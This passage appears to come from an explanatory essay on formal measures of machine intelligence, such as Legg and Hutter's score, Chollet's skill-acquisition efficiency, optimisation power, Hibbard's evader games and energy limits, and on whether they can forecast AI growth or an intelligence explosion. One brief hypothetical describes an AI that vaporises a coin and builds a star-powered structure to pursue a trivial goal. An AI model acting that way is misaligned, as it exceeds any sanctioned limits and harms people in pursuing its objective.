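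One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and utility is 1 for every step that a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. A square of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting patterns, and the best is the one that keeps the heart alive longest on average. An agent that starts from this pattern might have to detect gliders and get out of their way.

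Because there are finitely many starting programs, one of them must have the highest value. But that value is the maximum for one utility function and one set of probabilities, so it doesn't measure success at many different goals. Orseau and Ring also admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that the framework assumes nothing about how the agent observes its environment, and so gives no way to calculate ρ. The definition therefore gives designers a quantity to maximise but doesn't indicate how high its maximum is.

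*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also has the environment simulate the agent and uses that environment as the reference machine. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but only someone who knows the environment's rules could use it to measure complexity.

Orseau and Ring say their definition avoids the problem of agents that reason about themselves because it only compares the values of programs. Anyone who wants to build such an agent still faces the problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a model by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares in which an agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. If the agent uses a naive method of reasoning, it may put off an important task forever.

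*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, gives a central role to self-prediction. Its agents predict their own actions together with everything else, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that considers its choice independent of its copy's refuses, because it gets more by refusing whatever the copy does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability *q* expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5 − 4*q* from refusing, so it cooperates if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

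Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe. For the most general agents, the researchers meet this requirement with reflective oracles, the same idealised devices that Kim and Lee use. The result does not establish a maximum score, because "best" is relative to each agent's beliefs, and agents with different beliefs could receive very different rewards. It also does not show what an agent with limited computing power could achieve.

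### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise to those tasks. It treats skill as the output of this process rather than as intelligence itself, because a system with unlimited prior knowledge or practice can become very skilled while hardly being able to generalise at all.

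*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) paraphrases the formula as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. Suppose two programs with the same prior knowledge reach the same level in a new game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 1,000. The first used a hundredth of the experience. A third program, whose designers built in the winning strategy, plays at that level from the first move. The third program scores highest under Υ in this game, but low under Chollet's definition, because its skill came from its designers.

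A maximum for this kind of efficiency wouldn't limit what a system can do. A program that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person can still become the better player if it completes that practice in a fast simulation. The definition also leaves out computing time, so it doesn't determine what a finite computer could learn. And the result depends on the range of tasks. Chollet thinks researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence, starting from similar prior knowledge.

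*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence, but accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence. Skill matters at least as much as this efficiency for predicting what future systems could do, because a system can be dangerous or useful even if it learned inefficiently.

### Energy and heat

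Physics limits computing more directly, and some researchers have tried to turn this into a limit on intelligence. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers a search through all programs for the one that produced some data. The search takes at most about

running time of that program × 2^(H + 1)

steps, where H is the program's complexity in bits. Each extra bit doubles the cost. Özkural sets the limit at Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole universe and assumes a running time of 1. H can then be at most 397.6, so the search isn't guaranteed to discover anything more complex than about 400 bits without prior information.

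Prior information can greatly reduce the search. Suppose an 800-bit theory consists of 20 parts of 40 bits, and experiments can confirm each part separately. With the same assumption about running time, finding one part takes at most 2⁴¹ steps, or about 2.2 trillion. Finding all 20 takes at most about 44 trillion, which an ordinary computer could do within a day. Özkural also stresses learning step by step. His figure is a limit on blind search for the whole theory at once, which is not how scientists or trained models work.

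Heat sets another limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *k* × T × ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) puts the power of the human brain at about 20 watts. At a minimum of 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, that is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Even if each calculation erased 10,000 bits, the minimum power would be only about 0.3 watts. The paper concludes that physical laws don't prohibit an everyday device that computes as much as a brain.

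The calculation does not measure what the erasures achieve. A program that makes random chess moves and one that designs vaccines could erase the same number of bits per second. The calculation also does not show how many erasures a task requires, and a computer that works reversibly can avoid many of them.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to connect energy with ability. He replaces Υ with I, a weighted sum of a system's performance on a finite list of tasks. He then assumes that I is at most α × N, where N is the number of irreversible bit operations and α is a constant. Because each operation has a minimum energy cost, a system with score I needs at least

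*k* × T × ln 2 × I/α

joules. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) keeps the finite list of tasks and counts the energy for running a system separately from the energy for training or repairing it.

The formula's limit depends on α, whose value nobody knows. If some system could reach a perfect score of 1 with 10¹⁵ irreversible operations, α would have to be at least 10⁻¹⁵, and the formula would require at most about three millionths of a joule for that score. Finding the right α means finding the fewest operations that can produce a given level of performance, which is what a limit on ability should establish. Perrier acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversible operations is an assumption, and that it is unclear how generally it holds.

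Takahashi and Hayashi show that even the link between learning and heat depends on whether one counts the energy needed to prepare the memory. If someone supplies a memory full of zeros, a reversible circuit can copy information about the environment into it while releasing as little heat as one likes. A limit of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits learned per joule applies only when a system has to reuse its memory.

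Current training is far from that limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two Pythia language models trained on the same text. They estimate that training the larger one took about 4.4 billion more joules, and it needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token, or word fragment, of a test text. Over a billion tokens, that saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule of training. Over two billion tokens, the figure would be 0.2, although neither model would have learned anything more.

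## Whether the score can forecast growth in capability

The maximum of Υ doesn't show how well a future system could do any particular task, but Υ might still be useful for tracking progress. Forecasters could plot the best score each year and extend the line. This works only if they can interpret differences in score. If one system scores 0.60 and its successor 0.61, they need to know whether that is a large gain in capability, and whether it equals the gain from 0.20 to 0.21.

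### What a difference in score means

Because Υ is an average of rewards, the two steps are equal in the sense that each adds 0.01 to the reward an agent can expect in the universal mixture. But many other scales rank agents in the same order as Υ, and on most of them the two steps differ in size.

Hutter considers replacing a score I, whose maximum is 1, with 1/(1 − I), which makes a perfect score infinite. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 then becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.51 becomes a rise from 2 to about 2.04. The first rise is slightly smaller than the second on the old scale but more than 20,000 times as large on the new one.

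Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. On that scale, a gain of 0.001 is always a tiny improvement, and a perfect chess player is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, but not infinitely more so. This argument appeals to intuition, and the part about ratios is weak because ratios depend on where the scale has its zero, which is different in Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version of Υ.

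The new scale also has a sensible interpretation. If I is the probability that a system completes a task correctly, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks up to and including its first failure. That number matters most when a single mistake is decisive. A player who avoids a blunder on 99% of moves has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves without one, compared with about 90% for a player who avoids it on 99.9% of moves. Hutter suggests a similar effect, in which a tiny lead on Υ might decide which agent survives. He compares it to sports decided by split seconds, though he admits that the analogy is weak.

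However, Υ isn't a success rate, and its highest value, AIXI's score, is below 1. If AIXI scored 0.61, no agent could get more than about 2.6 on the new scale. Dividing 1 by the gap between an agent's score and AIXI's would remove the ceiling, but nobody knows AIXI's score. The result could also be misleading, because an agent that memorises enough of AIXI's early actions and then repeats one action forever could get a rescaled score of a million or more.

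### Bits of optimisation power

Other researchers have proposed scales that have no fixed top. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from an agent's preferences and measures how rare an equally good outcome is:

bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least this well without the agent, which halves with each extra bit.

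The scale has no upper limit, but each task has a maximum score. With eight equally likely outcomes, no agent can score more than 3 bits. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. The AI scores about 1 bit even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power its search for any remaining coin.

Another comment compares two tasks that both require writing 10 million bits. In the first, the bits must be all 0s or all 1s. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, although a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though most people would call this task harder. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy only because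 people immediately see a short program for it. Someone who could only try random strings would find it harder than the song.

He also defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, not as the number of bits in one domain. This definition doesn't specify which domains count or by how much, whereas Legg and Hutter specify both with their weights. One commenter suggests using Solomonoff's prior with a simple reference machine, but the number of bits would then depend on the choice of machine, as Υ does.

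Optimisation power also includes advantages that have little to do with intelligence. In another comment's example, a village idiot who knows the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimisation power than Einstein. The formula also uses only the order of the outcomes, so second place out of three is worth about 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as first or barely better than third. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that accounts for such differences but doesn't find a satisfactory one.

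### Harder and harder opponents

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard objects that Υ counts reward from the first cycle, although we give people time to learn before judging their intelligence. He proposes instead a game in which the agent tries to predict each bit chosen by an opponent, the evader. Both choose at the same moment and then see each other's choice. The agent beats an evader if it eventually stops making errors.

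In the version for machines with limited memory, level *m* contains every evader with at most *m* internal states. An agent's score is the highest level at which it beats every evader, together with the last round in which it makes an error at that level. An evader with only one state can react only to the agent's previous guess, so level 1 has four evaders:

- one always plays 0
- one always plays 1
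- one copies the agent's previous guess
- one reverses the agent's previous guess

An agent that always guesses 0 fails against the second evader, so it scores 0. Another agent keeps the four rules in this order and follows the first one that still fits what it has seen. If the guess before round 1 counts as 0, its worst opponent is the fourth evader, which makes it guess wrong in rounds 1 and 3. The agent therefore passes level 1 with a time of 3. It fails level 2 because an evader with two states can alternate between 0 and 1, which none of the four rules predicts.

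Hibbard proves that for every level there is a finite-state agent that passes it, but that no finite-state agent passes them all, because an evader with enough states can simulate the agent and do the opposite of what it guesses. The scale therefore has no top, but its levels are not evenly spaced. Leaving aside the choice of starting state, an evader with *m* states can follow (2*m*)^(2*m*) different rules, which is 4 at level 1, 256 at level 2 and about 10²⁶ at level 10.

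For more powerful machines, Hibbard ranks evaders by computing time. His proposal measures an agent by how fast the computing time of the evaders it beats can grow as the game goes on. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separate this idea from his method of turning growth rates into numbers, which they replace with several alternatives.

One alternative uses ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, the next is ω + 1, and so on. The table shows the ordinals that correspond to some limits on an evader's computing steps after *n* rounds.

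| Limit on steps | Ordinal |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| *n* | ω |
| *n* + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 2*n* | ω · 2 |
| *n*² | ω² |
| *n*^*n* | ω^ω |

An agent that beats every evader that stays below *n*² steps, but not every evader that stays below *n*³, scores between ω² and ω³.

Alexander and Hibbard prove that ordinary numbers can't measure all growth rates. Suppose a measure gave faster-growing functions higher numbers and had no upper limit. We could then list functions with measures above 0, 1, 2 and so on, and define a new function whose *n*th value is the sum of the *n*th values of the functions up to number *n* on the list. The new function outgrows every function on the list, so its measure would have to exceed every whole number, which no ordinary number does. Alexander raised the same difficulty about rewards.

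The ordinal scores have a clearer meaning than Hibbard's levels, where a lead of one level indicates little about how much harder the opponents are. But each list of ordinals ends somewhere, and every agent that passes the end gets the same score, infinity. Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) scores an agent without opponents, by the ordinals the agent could describe if it had infinite time to invent notations for them. The proposal relies on a conjecture that describing larger ordinals always requires more intelligence.

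None of these scales is much use to a forecaster. A trend line needs numbers that can be plotted against years, and ordinals such as ω² don't provide them. The scores also depend on what happens over infinitely many rounds. Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can decide, in general, which of two agents ranks higher on Hibbard's scale. For example, an agent could play badly until some other program finishes and play well from then on, so ranking it would require knowing whether that program ever finishes.

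A system also gets 0 if it never stops making occasional errors against the evader that always plays 1, even if it wins 99.9% of rounds. Hibbard suggests requiring only a certain share of correct guesses. Alexander and Hibbard point out that an AI system could get a score by following an instruction to play the game, but they accept that a system might be poor at this game and very intelligent in other ways.

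### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

With so many possible scales, a claim that AI is improving exponentially may reflect the choice of scale more than AI itself. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

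Ord asks which claims about an intelligence explosion avoid this problem. He writes A for capability and f(A) for its rate of growth. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed for A to become infinite is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral is finite, capability A has a singularity, meaning that it passes every finite level before the time t*. This happens if the growth rate is A², but not if it is A, which gives exponential growth. If the growth rate is A × log A, capability grows faster than any exponential but has no singularity.

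The table shows one process on three scales. The process starts at a level of 1 and has a growth rate of A². The last scale reverses Hutter's transformation.

| Time | A | log₂ A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

The singularity remains after the change to logarithms, because a quantity and its logarithm either both grow without limit or both stay bounded. Ord calls measures related in this way "similar". Faster-than-exponential growth may not remain faster than exponential. If A grows as 2 to the power of t², its logarithm grows only as t². On the last scale, even the singularity disappears, and the score rises steadily to 1.

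In physics, a coordinate singularity is one that a change of measurement can remove. Early descriptions of black holes had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. An essential singularity, such as the one at a black hole's centre, remains whatever coordinates are used. Ord's example of a coordinate singularity in AI is the average time between a system's failures. It becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability, which is possible without any paradox.

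Υ is bounded, so it isn't similar to any measure that can grow without limit. It can't have a singularity, whatever happens to AI, and even if Υ levelled off, that wouldn't rule out explosive growth in speed or the number of tasks completed. Conversely, Ord points out that a system with unlimited computing power might still do badly in areas where no automatic check can tell good answers from bad ones.

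### Feedback loops and earlier limits

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve one version at a time. Ord defines the generation time as the length of one round of improvement, in which a system helps to produce a better one. He proves that capability has a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over successive rounds. The size of the gain in each round matters little. A fixed gain is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough, but if they don't, no gain, however large, will produce a singularity.

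In an old model of Solomonoff's, AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later round takes one month. There is then no singularity, but once rounds take a month, computers still become 4,096 times faster each year.

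Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, and improving the main phase of a model's training might take months. Some changes to the software around a model take only seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly unless the model itself changes. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI takes over research, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

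The plateau could come from several limits:

- what even a perfect reasoner could do
- the energy and matter within reach
- the best that silicon chips can do
- the best that neural networks can do
- missing training data
- weaknesses in the system that starts the process

The maximum of Υ is a limit of the first kind. Any of the other kinds could stop progress much earlier, and we can't tell when from the maximum of Υ.

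Measurements over a few years also can't show whether the integral for t* is finite, because that depends on growth at every future level of capability. Fast growth now can be followed by slow growth, or the reverse. If a measure rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be accelerating, but continuing the pattern would not produce a singularity. Ord adds that growth can be dangerous without changing shape. If AI merely made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

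### What forecasters extrapolate

People who forecast AI progress use measures of performance on selected tasks instead of Υ. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. It uses benchmark stitching, a method that *From AGI to ASI* recommends for extrapolation because it can compare systems that took different tests. The method estimates an ability C for each system, and a difficulty D and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that

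expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 0.1, a system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one 20 points above it scores 88%, and one 60 points above it scores 99.8%. Each benchmark stops distinguishing between systems as their scores approach 100%, but harder benchmarks can extend the scale. As with Elo ratings, each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in the odds.

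Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169. At that yearly rate, the record would reach 188 in November 2027. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 14-point gain would multiply the odds of success by about four, but it doesn't show which new tasks a system could do.

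The evaluation group METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and forecasters extend that trend. According to Ord, the longest tasks in the test take people 16 hours, and METR says that the current version can't measure longer horizons.

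Longer tasks would remove this practical limit, but Ord also sees a theoretical one. The horizon resembles the average time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. If failures are equally likely in every minute of work, a system with a horizon of 16 hours completes 96% of one-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 1,600 hours completes 99.96%. Even with an infinite horizon, a system might lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

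The Remote Labor Index is closest to a direct measure of economic usefulness. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The results are 13 months apart, and the table projects them another 13 months ahead in three ways.

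| Assumption | December 2027 |
|---|---|
| The index gains the same number of percentage points | 80% |
| The odds of success multiply by the same factor | 95% |
| The percentage multiplies by the same factor | 682% |

The last forecast is impossible, but the two results don't show which of the others is better. At 100% the index would stop measuring progress, though later systems could still do the same projects faster or take on harder ones.

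The next table compares these measures with Υ.

| Measure | What forecasters extend | Where it stops working | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points gained per year | When systems solve nearly every benchmark in it | 174 |
| METR time horizon | Doubling time | At 16 hours with the current tasks | No valid estimate above 16 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects completed well enough | At 100% | 41.3% |
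| Υ | Nothing so far | At AIXI's score | None for a frontier model |

### From compute to Υ

Computing power has the steadiest trend. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year, hardware improvements increase computing per dollar about 1.5-fold, spending on computing grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product of these factors is about 11, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in ten years.

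How a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute translates into capability is much less certain. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, progress is linear. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also increases tenfold every year. *From AGI to ASI* says that no definitive answer is possible, and either answer would also depend on the scale used to measure capability.

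Turning such trends into a forecast of Υ would take several steps:

1. Choose a reference machine and keep it fixed, together with the rules for discounting or the length of an episode.
2. Draw a large random sample of environments from that machine and test current frontier systems on them. The software around each model would have to stay the same, because it can change the results enormously.
3. Repeat the test on several generations of systems whose effective compute is known.
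4. Fit a curve that relates effective compute, or an index such as Epoch's, to the score.
5. Check the curve's predictions against later systems.

Nobody appears to have used the score to forecast growth in capability. The published AIQ scores cover small reinforcement learning programs, not successive frontier models. *From AGI to ASI* discusses both Υ and the growth of compute, but doesn't connect them with a numerical forecast.

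The fourth step would be hard even with good data, because a bounded score must level off and the forecast depends on where. Suppose the best score rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in a year, and a forecaster fits the usual S-shaped curve, the logistic. The forecast for the next year is 0.36 if the curve levels off at 1, but 0.27 if it levels off at 0.30. AIXI's score would be an upper limit on the plateau, but nobody knows what that score is, and real systems might level off far below it.

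A correct forecast of Υ might also miss the changes that people care about. Even a million complex tasks together can have almost no weight in Υ. If freelance projects are that complex, a rise in success from 2.5% to 41.3% across all of them would barely change the score, unless the same systems also improved in much simpler environments. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to how much paid work AI will do next year, even if we don't know which curve to fit.
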